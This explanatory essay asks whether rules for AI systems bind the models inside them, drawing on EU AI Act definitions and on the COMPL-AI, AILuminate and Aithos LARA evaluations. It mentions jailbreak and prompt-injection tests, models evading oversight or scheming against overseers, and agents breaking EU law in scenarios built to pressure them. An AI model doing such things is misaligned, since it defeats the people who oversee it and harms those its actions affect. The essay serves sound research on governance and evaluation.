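# Whether guidelines for AI systems imply requirements for AI models

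## What do "AI model", "AI system" and "system-level guideline" mean?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, official guidance and voluntary principles that governments, standards bodies and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these texts concern AI *systems*, such as a chatbot, a credit-scoring service or a tool that ranks job applications. A system includes an interface, stored data, settings and the people who run it. Nearly every system also contains at least one AI *model*, the trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Researchers and regulators often read a rule for systems as if it also applied to the model inside. They reason that because the model is part of the system, the requirements on the model must be a subset of the requirements on the system.

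Whether that reasoning works depends first on what "model" and "system" mean. The official definitions are less settled than one would expect, given that who must obey which law depends on them.

### The official definitions

The most widely copied definition of "AI system" comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that its member countries chose from the start to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. Under the definition they agreed in 2023, an AI system is a machine-based system that, for a stated or implicit objective, infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The OECD says much less about models. It describes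 a model as "a core component of an AI system" that makes inferences from inputs, and warns that people interpret the word in different ways.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has almost the same definition of a system. Its list of definitions, *Article 3*, has 68 entries but none for "AI model". It does define "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for a model that can perform many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products, but that definition uses the undefined term "AI model". Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, partly clarifies the term. According to the recital, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own"; they first need further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission repeats this passage in its published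 answers to questions about the Act and applies it to AI agents, which are programs that act on their surroundings, for instance by sending commands to other software. In the Commission's view, an agent will usually count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected existing definitions of the two terms. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI system", "AI model" or a synonym. Of the 896 records they found, 37 passed screening. They also read regulations, standards and policy documents by hand, mainly from the EU, the United States and China, and extracted more than 80 definitions. The two searches together yielded 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models and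 related terms.

The ratio is rough, because a definition that turned up in both searches counted twice, the academic search covered only English, and many of the definitions paraphrase one another. Still, the imbalance fits the history, since people writing rules have mostly worried about systems. Sun and colleagues traced most of the official definitions to a few sources, mainly Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and the OECD's 2019 documents. The OECD's wording passed into the main international standard on AI terminology, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the EU AI Act.

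The OECD has changed what it means by "model". In 2019 a model was an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment", something like a map. A separate part, called the operational logic, turned sensor input into recommendations or actions. In 2022 the OECD merged the two when it simplified its framework. Its diagram now had "AI model" where the operational logic had been, while the text kept the map-like definition and added that a model can interact with its environment. Sun and colleagues think this addition is wrong. They point out that a model trained to play a video game produces probabilities for the possible moves, and other software makes the move. By 2024, they found, a single OECD memorandum used "model" in five senses, including a component, a representation, and any function from inputs to outputs.

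The definition of "model" affects whether a rule for systems seems to apply to models. If a model is just a map, few people would ask whether it complies with a rule about how a chatbot treats its customers. If a model is the whole mapping from a system's input to its output, then model and system are nearly the same thing, and a rule for one looks like a rule for the other. Some of the appeal of reading system rules as model rules may come from shifting between these definitions, but this is an untested conjecture.

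Sun and colleagues propose narrower working definitions that cover only today's neural networks. An AI model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under these definitions, a model produces outputs from inputs but does not interact with the world until somebody builds a system around it.

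### Sorting the parts of a chatbot

A shop's customer-service chatbot is an AI system built on a large language model (a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce more text). Sun and colleagues count a part of such a system as belonging to the model if it is a lasting component of the system and consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They make one exception for the architecture, the exact specification of the computation. It isn't trained, but they count it as part of the model because the parameters cannot produce anything without it.

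| Part of the chatbot | What it does | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold most of what training produced | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Fixes how the weights transform an input | No | Yes |
| Adapter | Small trained add-on that adjusts the frozen weights, for example to the shop's products | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing written instructions that apply to every conversation | No | No |
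| Retrieval database | Return policies, stock lists and so on, from which software adds passages to the model's input | No | No |
| Temperature setting | Controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word | No | No |
| Rule-based filter | Blocks messages that match a fixed list | No | No |
| Trained filter | A classifier that scores messages and blocks some | Yes | Disputed |

The table omits the customer's message because it is temporary data, not part of the configuration. It omits activations, the intermediate numbers computed while the model produces an answer, for the same reason. Engineers call them "model activations", but they don't persist after the computation ends.

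The row for the trained filter is hard to settle. Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" in one place and "yes in some cases" in another. Elsewhere they offer a rule that trained parts belong to one model if they work together on a single inference and cannot do that job separately. Under this rule, an adapter is part of the model it adjusts. The most natural reading seems to be that a filter that can classify messages by itself is a second model in the same system, although they do not quite say so. An ordinary chatbot may therefore contain several models, which makes the phrase "the model" ambiguous.

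A retrieval database is not part of the model, but whether it belongs to the system may depend on how the builders integrated it. The same may be true of the tools that an agent can call.

The system prompt seems easy to classify under Sun and colleagues' definition, which places it outside the model, but policymakers have not always classified it the same way. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes layers of instructions from different people. The company that trained the model sets baseline rules, the application's developer adds instructions for a particular use, and the user may add standing preferences, which have the lowest priority. Each may not see what the others wrote. The paper also examines the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is written for providers of *models* but includes such prompts in a broader "model specification".

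It can also be unclear when two models count as the same model. For the AI Act, the European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, for legal certainty. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. But Sun and colleagues point out that a little extra training can change behaviour a great deal, and can even remove safety guardrails. A test result for "the model" in the legal sense may therefore hold for one version but not for another.

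Some companies have changed their own labels. OpenAI published a "model card", a document describing a model, for GPT-3 in 2020, and switched to "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the old name for Gemini 3 Pro, though that model card also covers product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues attribute the change to products that now include more than the model itself.

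Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difference between an AI model and an AI system. Fable and Mythos are the same language model in two configurations. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. For the previous pair, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, found little, and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is sensible for a property that depends mainly on the model's weights, but not for the biology safeguards, which differ between the two configurations.

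A criminal case in Shanghai depended on the same distinction. In September 2025, a district court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app only gave users access to it. The court focused on what they had built around the model, including changes to the system prompt and the configuration of safety constraints. The developers appealed. Sun and colleagues, who describe the case, reach the same result as the court using their own definitions.

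### Whom guidelines address, and how strictly

A system-level guideline is any law, standard, official guidance or principle whose text addresses AI systems, services or their use. A model-level requirement is a condition that the model itself must meet and that a tester can check without the rest of the system.

Guidelines also address people, and the Act's names for their roles are useful beyond Europe. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A *downstream provider* builds a system that integrates a model. A *deployer* uses a system professionally. In the shop's case, the company that trained the language model is the model's provider, the software firm that built the chatbot is the downstream provider, and the shop is the deployer. One company can have more than one role.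 Under the Act, a company that builds a chatbot on its own model is also a downstream provider.

The Act's rules on systems apply to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, whereas its rules on general-purpose models apply only to the provider, as the European Commission notes. An employer who buys staff licences for a model already on the EU market does not have to verify that the model complies. Control is also uneven, since the software firm can quickly rewrite its system prompt but may be unable to change the weights.

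Guidelines differ just as much in legal force. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most initiatives worldwide consist of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and that the EU stands out for choosing binding rules.

A recent binding example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Among other things, it forbids providers to market AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has taken reasonable safety measures. Deployers are forbidden only to use a system to generate such material. Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take. Some change the model, such as cleaning the data and training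 the model to refuse. Others operate outside it, such as prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The provider may choose among them, as long as the measures are reasonable for the specific system and demonstrably work.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) is voluntary and written mainly for managers at firms that develop or provide AI systems. It defines "AI system" and "AI model" separately, limits its main scope to "LLM systems" (systems with a large language model as a component), and defines a safety evaluation as a judgement about whether a system is appropriate. A few pages later, however, it gives the purpose of such an evaluation as maintaining or improving the safety of "an AI model or AI system", without explaining why it adds models. Slips like this can make a guideline for systems look like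 a guideline for models.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the law requires the shop's chatbot to let customers know they are dealing with a machine. Someone who thinks this requirement also matters for the language model inside the chatbot could mean any of three things.

The *subset claim* is that every requirement on the model is also a requirement on the system. For example, if a chatbot's model must not pass itself off as human, then the chatbot must not do so either.

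The *transfer claim* is that a requirement on the system is also a requirement on the model inside it. The claim implies, for example, that if a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, the model must disclose it too.

The *sufficiency claim* is that a model meeting the requirement ensures that the system meets the guideline, or is at least good evidence that it will. One such claim is that the finished chatbot will satisfy the law because, in testing, the model's answers included a disclosure that they came from a machine.

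*M* is the set of requirements on the model, and *S* is the set of requirements on the system. The subset claim is that *M* ⊆ *S*, and the transfer claim is the converse, *S* ⊆ *M*. The sufficiency claim is of a different type, because it concerns which things meet a requirement, not which things are subject to it. A person can accept any one of the three and reject the other two without contradiction, so each needs its own argument.

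Sun and colleagues read the OECD's wording to mean that all parts of the model are necessarily parts of the system. This statement is about components, so a further step is needed to reach the subset claim, which is about requirements.

People often state the first claim but rely on the second or the third. They say that the model is part of the system, so its requirements are a subset of the system's. They rely on transfer when they then test a bare model against a duty listed for systems, as the benchmark COMPL-AI does with the EU AI Act. If they also treat a good score as a sign that products built on the model will comply, they rely on sufficiency.

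## How are guidelines for systems turned into tests of models?

Few guidelines for AI systems come with a way to measure whether a system follows them. Researchers who want to measure this usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most established benchmarks for language models test the model alone. COMPL-AI was the first attempt to cover the whole EU AI Act with benchmarks. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), from ETH Zurich, the Sofia research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, designed it and described it in *COMPL-AI Framework*, published in October 2024 and revised in February 2025. According to INSAIT (2024), a European Commission spokesperson publicly welcomed the release.

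### From the Act to a score

Guldimann and colleagues started by collecting every requirement in the Act. The Act has separate lists for high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as education or critical infrastructure), for general-purpose models, and for general-purpose models so capable that they pose a "systemic risk". A few other rules apply to systems that do certain things, such as talk to people. They combined all the lists because a language model can end up in a product to which several of them apply. They cited Recital 97, under which the rules for general-purpose models still apply after someone builds the model into a system.

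That recital extends a rule for models to systems. The team then did the reverse and applied rules for systems to models, which relies on the transfer claim. They gave a practical reason for this but no legal one. To keep the project feasible, they did not assume "access to system components beyond the AI model", and they tested the model against system requirements as far as they could. They labeled each requirement with the kind of model or system it came from, so a careful user can trace a score back to its source, but an average score doesn't show these labels.

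They then sorted the requirements under six principles for AI systems that the Act sets out in Recital 27, such as transparency and fairness. They gave each requirement a name that language-model researchers already use, and matched it to existing benchmarks where they could. Each benchmark produced a score between 0 and 1, and they took unweighted averages at each level, reasoning that the Act does not rank its requirements. They tested 12 models, nine with downloadable weights and three closed ones.

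| Requirement in the Act | What the team tested in the model | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Nothing | None |
| Corrigibility | Nothing | None |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Answers to 74 yes/no questions about being human | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Privacy | Recall of personal details from training data | 1 for every model |
| Cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks written into the prompt | 0.27 to 0.80 |
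| Marking AI-generated text | Presence of a watermark | 0 for every model |

### What the translation keeps and loses

**Human oversight.** The first principle is that people should be able to control and oversee AI systems. Guldimann and colleagues judged that this concerns society and whole systems and does not impose "any technical requirements on the base models". This is probably right for most oversight measures, such as a stop button or a trained reviewer with enough time to look at each decision. But the Act's wording does not explain why they translated the transparency principle into technical requirements and not this one, because both concern how "AI systems" are "developed and used". More likely, they looked for properties that researchers already measure in language models and found none here.

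The team did turn one part of human oversight into a model test. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly. The team classified this as interpretability and measured it by calibration, which means that a model that is 80% confident should be right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated model could help an overseer if someone designs an interface that displays the model's confidence.

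**Corrigibility.** Guldimann and colleagues based this requirement on Article 7, which lists factors for deciding whether to add a type of system to the high-risk category and does not itself impose a duty on systems. One factor is whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, as a bank can when it has refused a loan. AI safety researchers normally use "corrigibility" to mean an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Guldimann and colleagues did not measure the requirement, partly because it has no agreed technical definition and partly because it depends strongly on components other than the model. The second reason also applies to several requirements that they did measure.

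Article 50 is the source of the duty in the shop example to let people know that they are dealing with a machine. The team generated 74 scenarios, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading. Each ended in a yes/no question that the model should answer by saying it is not human. Three models answered correctly every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was correct in 59% of cases and Yi-34B in about a third.

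The result is informative, because a chatbot built on a model that insists it is a person will probably deceive somebody. But the test covers only what the model says when a user asks, whereas the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI even if they never ask. The shop could meet that duty with one line above the chat window, whatever its model would have answered, and a telephone service whose model had a perfect score could still fail to tell its callers.

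**Privacy.** The Act leaves EU data protection law in force for any personal data that providers and deployers handle. In a finished product, this includes chat logs and customer records. Guldimann and colleagues reasoned that, for a model in isolation, the only question is whether somebody can extract private data that was in the training set. They gave each model a piece of context, such as a person's name, and checked whether it produced the associated detail, such as an email address. Because they could not see most of the models' training data, they took their examples from the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used. Every model scored a perfect 1, but the team wrote that current benchmarks cannot detect memorisation in any of the models, and called their own privacy and copyright tests largely ineffective.

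**Cybersecurity.** Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and mentions measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The team tested only attacks made through text input: jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. One benchmark contains attempts to hijack the model's task or make it reveal its instructions, and another contains 14 scenarios in which the model must keep to a rule. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, at 0.80. The team left out detecting and responding to attacks, as well as everything about who can log in to the system.

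Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. The usual technique is a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words. Guldimann and colleagues explain that popular methods adjust the sampling process, in which software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues' definitions leave the temperature setting outside the model, so by those definitions sampling belongs to the system. Guldimann and colleagues nevertheless scored every model 0 for lacking "a baked-in watermarking scheme" and concluded that the models do not comply. They included this zero in the transparency average, which lowered GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score from about 0.95 to 0.71.

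The Act obliges providers to document the capabilities of a system or model and to inform the people who build on it. The team turned this duty into scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding. A mediocre model with honest documentation would satisfy the duty but score badly.

### From scores to claims about compliance

Guldimann and colleagues stated that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that they cannot judge compliance from its scores until concrete standards exist. They made a stronger claim about documentation, arguing that developers disclose so little about training and data that nobody could lawfully build a high-risk system on any of the models they examined. This step from model to system is better supported than the others because a downstream provider cannot easily reconstruct facts about training data that the model's developer keeps secret.

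Publicity about the results was less careful. The headline of INSAIT's article on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek announced regulatory flaws, and the article described the models' low rate of offensive text as an important aspect of their compliance with the Act. INSAIT had tested these models without any product around them.

The 2024 scores ranged from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo, models that have long since been superseded. On the software's current page, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the maintainers explain that they rebuilt the test suite on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. They are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy for the strongest models or whose questions may have leaked into training data. They also changed how they score some tests, and they warn against comparing old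 and new scores, even on the same benchmark. A public leaderboard lists the newer results.

The update is still under way. Of the 27 tests now listed, nine measure capabilities, one covers disclosure and two cover attacks through the prompt. None covers human oversight, corrigibility, privacy, copyright or watermarks, although the page still lists human oversight and privacy among the six principles that organise the suite. Removing a privacy test that every model passes is an improvement, but no other privacy test has replaced it. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI also plan to add the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which would help because that chapter is already addressed to model providers.

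### How much of the rules do benchmarks cover?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) started from the benchmarks that developers already use and asked how much of the Code of Practice those benchmarks would cover. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five came from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the risk-related property that each one tests. Three language models tried the same task, and the researchers used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions.

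The Code sorts the sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances, which arise when people use a model through an interface. Prandi and colleagues point out that affordances are "not properties of the model alone", and describe the interplay of all three as central to the rules. They mapped the benchmarks only to the 13 capabilities and nine propensities. This is understandable, since a list of test questions has no interface, but it means that their coverage figures leave out affordances, the part of the risk that comes from the system.

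Even within the model's share, coverage was uneven. In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. One question could count under several categories. Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber skills, and only 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

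The researchers also grouped the categories under the Code's four systemic risks, using their own mapping because the Code does not supply one. By this count, 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control over AI.

Some of the gaps come from how the study chose its six benchmarks. It excluded coding tests as too remote from safety, although coding skill matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its inventory shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used a biosecurity benchmark from SecureBio, but that benchmark is not among the six. The study also left out confidential testing by outside evaluators, because it aimed to find out what companies can show in public. The large numbers, meanwhile, overstate coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the study counted any wrong answer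 as a hallucination. The study is therefore good evidence that popular public benchmarks in 2025 were a poor basis for claiming compliance, but weaker evidence about what developers tested in private.

The Code's list of *model* capabilities includes evading human oversight. Oversight may depend mostly on the system, but a model that conceals its actions from the people watching it can defeat a well-designed procedure. COMPL-AI therefore seems to have concluded too quickly that human oversight places no requirements on the model.

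### Models placed in a job

Some testers recreate a small part of the system by giving the model a role. Singapore is a useful example because its fair hiring rules do not address AI developers. The *Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices* (2023) from TAFEP, an alliance of government, unions and employers, are for employers, and TAFEP has kept the responsibility with them since they began to use AI. Its *Fair Hiring First, AI Second* (2025) states that "Employers - not algorithms - remain accountable" for hiring decisions. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written answer to PQ on strengthening safeguards for employment related AI* also holds employers to the guidelines when they deploy AI tools.

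Meanwhile GovTech, the government's technology agency, scores models on some of the same work. An early version of its test, the *Responsible AI Benchmark*, placed each model in four roles: general chatbot, career adviser, physics tutor and writer of job descriptions. GovTech described these as "application-level tests", but it scored the model. In each role, testers sent the model harmful prompts specific to Singapore, some of them from local web forums, and counted how many it refused. The current version, the *Responsible AI Bench*, uses 50 such prompts and reports an average refusal rate of 87%. It also scores models on fairness and on a task with retrieved documents.

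A model that refuses hateful requests helps an employer with only a small part of recruitment, so a high refusal rate does not show that the model is safe for that use. TAFEP describes fair hiring as judging candidates on merit, by job-related criteria applied consistently to everyone. This duty concerns how the employer treats many candidates over time. A refusal test would not catch a polite job advertisement that puts off older applicants for no good reason, because the advertisement contains no insult.

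In *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026), the Aithos Foundation, a research group that studies decision-making by AI, directly described models as breaking the law. It reported that leading models violated EU law in up to 93% of tested scenarios. Its tool, LARA, tests models within much more of a system than COMPL-AI does. Each model acts as an agent with written instructions, tools such as email and customer records, and a simulated user. Ten scenarios each target one provision of the AI Act or of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

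In one scenario, a customer-service agent has instructions to sell upgrades to everybody, and a confused elderly customer writes in about routine device notifications. In another, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace messages, which Aithos counts as a prohibited inference of emotions at work. A second AI model plays the user, supplies the tools' responses, and steers the conversation so that the agent must break the law to do its job. Three more models compare the transcript with the legal text and give a verdict, which human reviewers, some of them lawyers, can overrule. The models' verdicts matched the reviewers' in 96.7% of cases.

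Over more than 3,000 runs with 12 models, average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. No model ever passed the workplace scenario. Comparing the models is informative because they all faced the same surroundings, but the absolute rates are much harder to interpret. The second AI model could read the tested model's private reasoning and use it to overcome resistance, and Aithos warns that the rates do not carry over to real deployments. The surroundings were also designed so that an obedient agent breaks the law, so an employer who never asks for emotional profiles of staff would not get this result from the same model.

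Critics asked why a model should follow EU law when nobody had told it to. Aithos answered with a second experiment, reported in *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026). In the instructions, Aithos named the jurisdiction, told the model to obey EU law, quoted the relevant provisions and gave worked examples of breaches. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. Aithos concluded that deployers "cannot instruct their way to compliance".

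This is fairly convincing as a finding about instructions. But Aithos added no filters, external classifiers or human reviewers, so it leaves open whether a deployer can comply by other means. One reader objected that the deployer in these scenarios is still ordering the illegal act, so the experiment tests which of two conflicting orders a model obeys. Another replied that such conflicts are realistic, since a legal department could write one part of the instructions and a marketing department the other.

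In the same follow-up, Aithos also tested how often models did things that their developers' usage policies forbid. The rate ran from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, according to AI judges whose verdicts no human had corrected. As Aithos points out, most of these policies bind customers and contain no promise about how the model will behave. It found such promises in only two documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A model that helps a customer break a usage policy has not broken a rule addressed to it, although its developer may well want it to refuse.

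Like Aithos, EuroSafeAI grades models against law. Its *Research Output* describes an index that scores frontier models from 0 to 100 on four dimensions, which the group derives from the AI Act, European human rights case law and its own protocols.

### Grading the system instead

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks, tests a different unit in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) calls this unit the "system under test", meaning a general-purpose chatbot. Testers send the chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice, and a group of specialised models judges each reply. The chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based mainly on how its rate of bad replies compares with a reference system's.

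Ghosh and colleagues ask users to interpret the results "strictly as system-level risk and reliability measurements". Under their rules, developers who advertise a grade may not change the system prompt, the weights or the safety features from those tested. Anyone who adds a new system prompt to a graded system must present the combination as untested. The software firm that built the shop's chatbot wrote a new prompt, so it could not advertise the grade of the system it started from. The rule is incompatible with the sufficiency claim even when only one component has changed.

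The early results show why it matters what is being tested. In the English grades published under the title *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons listed two models from the French company Mistral twice each. Through Mistral's ordinary programming interface, both received Fair, which means more than 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference system. With output moderation, a filter on the replies, both received Good. The uncertainty in AILuminate's scores can span more than one grade, so these two one-grade improvements are modest evidence that the filter made the difference.

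MLCommons did not keep the distinction between systems and models perfectly clear. Its French results list "AI systems" separately from "bare models", which have no outside safeguards, and it advises users to look at the grade for the configuration they use. Its English list has no separate section for bare models. MLCommons also cautions that the tests have only negative predictive power, so a poor grade reveals a problem but a good one does not establish safety. However, it words this caution in terms of models, writing that a good result "does not mean that your model is safe".

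Ghosh and colleagues note that a company's API may include extra safeguards, whereas an open-weight model often relies on a separate filter that users have to install. One grade may therefore be for a system and the one next to it for a model. The benchmark also consists of single questions to a general chatbot, so even a grade for a whole system reveals little about a system built for one particular job.

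Others often drop the distinction between systems and models when they report the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* presents AILuminate's grades as safety ratings of "frontier models". Several models earned Good or Very Good under ordinary use, and all of those tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

In February 2026, a network of national AI institutes, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, announced that it agreed on several principles for evaluating models. It still listed how to extend evaluation from models to AI systems as a topic for discussion, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

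## Why would a rule for the system also bind the model?

People who apply a rule for systems to a bare model rarely explain why. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote that AI researchers treat safety as a property of models but hardly ever state this assumption. They suspect the assumption persists because it would be convenient if true. Companies could establish before release that a model was safe, researchers could rely on their technical methods, and a developer would be liable only if its safety guarantee failed.

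There are better reasons than convenience for applying the rule to the model, but nearly all of them are practical. They show why somebody should make the model meet the rule, and a person can accept them while still thinking that the rule itself covers only systems.

### The model writes the words

Many rules for AI systems concern what a system says or decides. If a shop's chatbot insults a customer or invents a refund policy, the language model wrote the offending sentence, and the interface only displayed it. A rule that the chatbot must not insult customers therefore seems to be a rule about the model too. This argument is strongest for products with little between the model and the user, because the system's output is then nearly the same text as the model's.

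The argument that a rule for the system also binds the model weakens as builders add other parts to the system. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output changes with its access to web search and with the interface testers use. The paper recommends recording how consistently a deployed system answers, which sources it uses and whether its safety mechanisms hold.

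The model determines even less of the result when the system is an agent. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, defines the system it tests as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*), where *M* is the model, *H* is the harness and *E* is the environment. The harness is the software around the model that determines which actions it can take, what information reaches it and what persists between steps. For example, an agent deletes a customer's records only if the model issues the command and the harness carries it out.

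### One repair for thousands of products

A flaw in a widely used model can turn up in every product built on it, so fixing the model can save thousands of developers from having to make their own fixes. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E mostly drew men when users asked for a "heroic firefighter" or a "CEO", until OpenAI took countermeasures. Otherwise, every developer who used DALL-E in an app would have had to notice the problem and work around it.

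But the repair also affects products with different needs. Mock and colleagues point out that automated lending has to meet high standards of fairness, while automated quality control in a factory usually does not. Requirements also conflict, and how to weigh them depends on what the product is for. The developer of a general model has to choose one compromise for all of these uses.

A fix also doesn't reach everyone if the developer has published the weights. Downloaded copies keep their old behaviour, and users can train a safeguard away. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper described a partial solution from a paper he worked on with EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. If developers remove much of the material on biological hazards from the training data, the model resists later attempts to retrain it for harmful biology.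 This safeguard is part of the weights, so downloaded copies include it.

### What testers and builders can reach

COMPL-AI's designers tested bare models partly because they could not assume access to anything else. Even invited reviewers can lack details about the rest of the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. DeepMind mentioned "internal deployment" but did not give full details of which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight.

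Lack of access to a system explains why someone tests its model instead, but it gives no reason to think that the rule applies to the model. A tester who gives this explanation should draw weaker conclusions about the product. Lack of access is also less common than the argument implies, since anybody can open an account with a public chatbot. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* recommends testing such interfaces alongside the programming interfaces that most benchmarks use. Testing both takes more work, and a company may change its product between two rounds of tests.

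Downstream builders have the opposite difficulty. The firm that built the shop's chatbot can see the whole product but can't inspect or correct the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the owner of an AI application may have no control over updates to the language model it depends on, whereas manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification. Mock and colleagues add that developers can build a service on a foundation model so quickly that one can't always expect them to check its quality.

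Mock and colleagues therefore want reviewers to ask whether the foundation model is trustworthy and, separately, whether the service built on it does its task correctly. They think the large model providers have so much market power that only regulation or pressure from customers will get them to answer the first question.

This is a strong case for putting some duty on the model's provider, but the duty need not copy the rule for the system. The provider can give the software firm information it lacks, for example by disclosing known weaknesses and giving notice of updates. The provider, in turn, knows nothing about the shop's customers or its return policy.

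### Outputs that are wrong anywhere

Some outputs, most clearly sexual abuse material depicting children, are unacceptable whatever the product, user or purpose, so a ban on systems that produce them can extend to the model without excluding any acceptable use. The ban on this material is also one of the hardest requirements to test. Intentionally generating it is illegal, so testers cannot simply prompt the model and count its failures. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preventing such material requires new approaches to AI safety.

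Even here the model is not the only place to act, since the EU's July 2026 amendment also accepts safeguards outside it.

Memorised copyrighted text is the other standard example. Mock and colleagues warn that foundation models may reproduce passages from a book in their training data and so infringe copyright. This case is less clear-cut than abuse material because the same text from the same model can be lawful in one product and unlawful in another. A publisher's internal tool that reproduces the publisher's own books infringes nobody's rights, and many countries allow short quotations.

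### A second line of defence

Safety engineers try to design a product so that no single failure causes harm. On this view, a well-behaved model is worth having even if the system also has a filter. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He said Anthropic trained Claude Fable to refuse offensive cyber tasks and also put a separate classifier in front of it to cut off malicious requests. He called the classifier "much dumber" than a language model and said this should make it harder to trick. His account of the training may be imprecise, since Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, but the two layers illustrate the idea.

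The gain from a second layer is easy to calculate. If a forbidden reply has to get past both the model's training and a filter on its output, then

*P*(harm) = *P*(model fails) × *P*(filter misses, given that the model failed).

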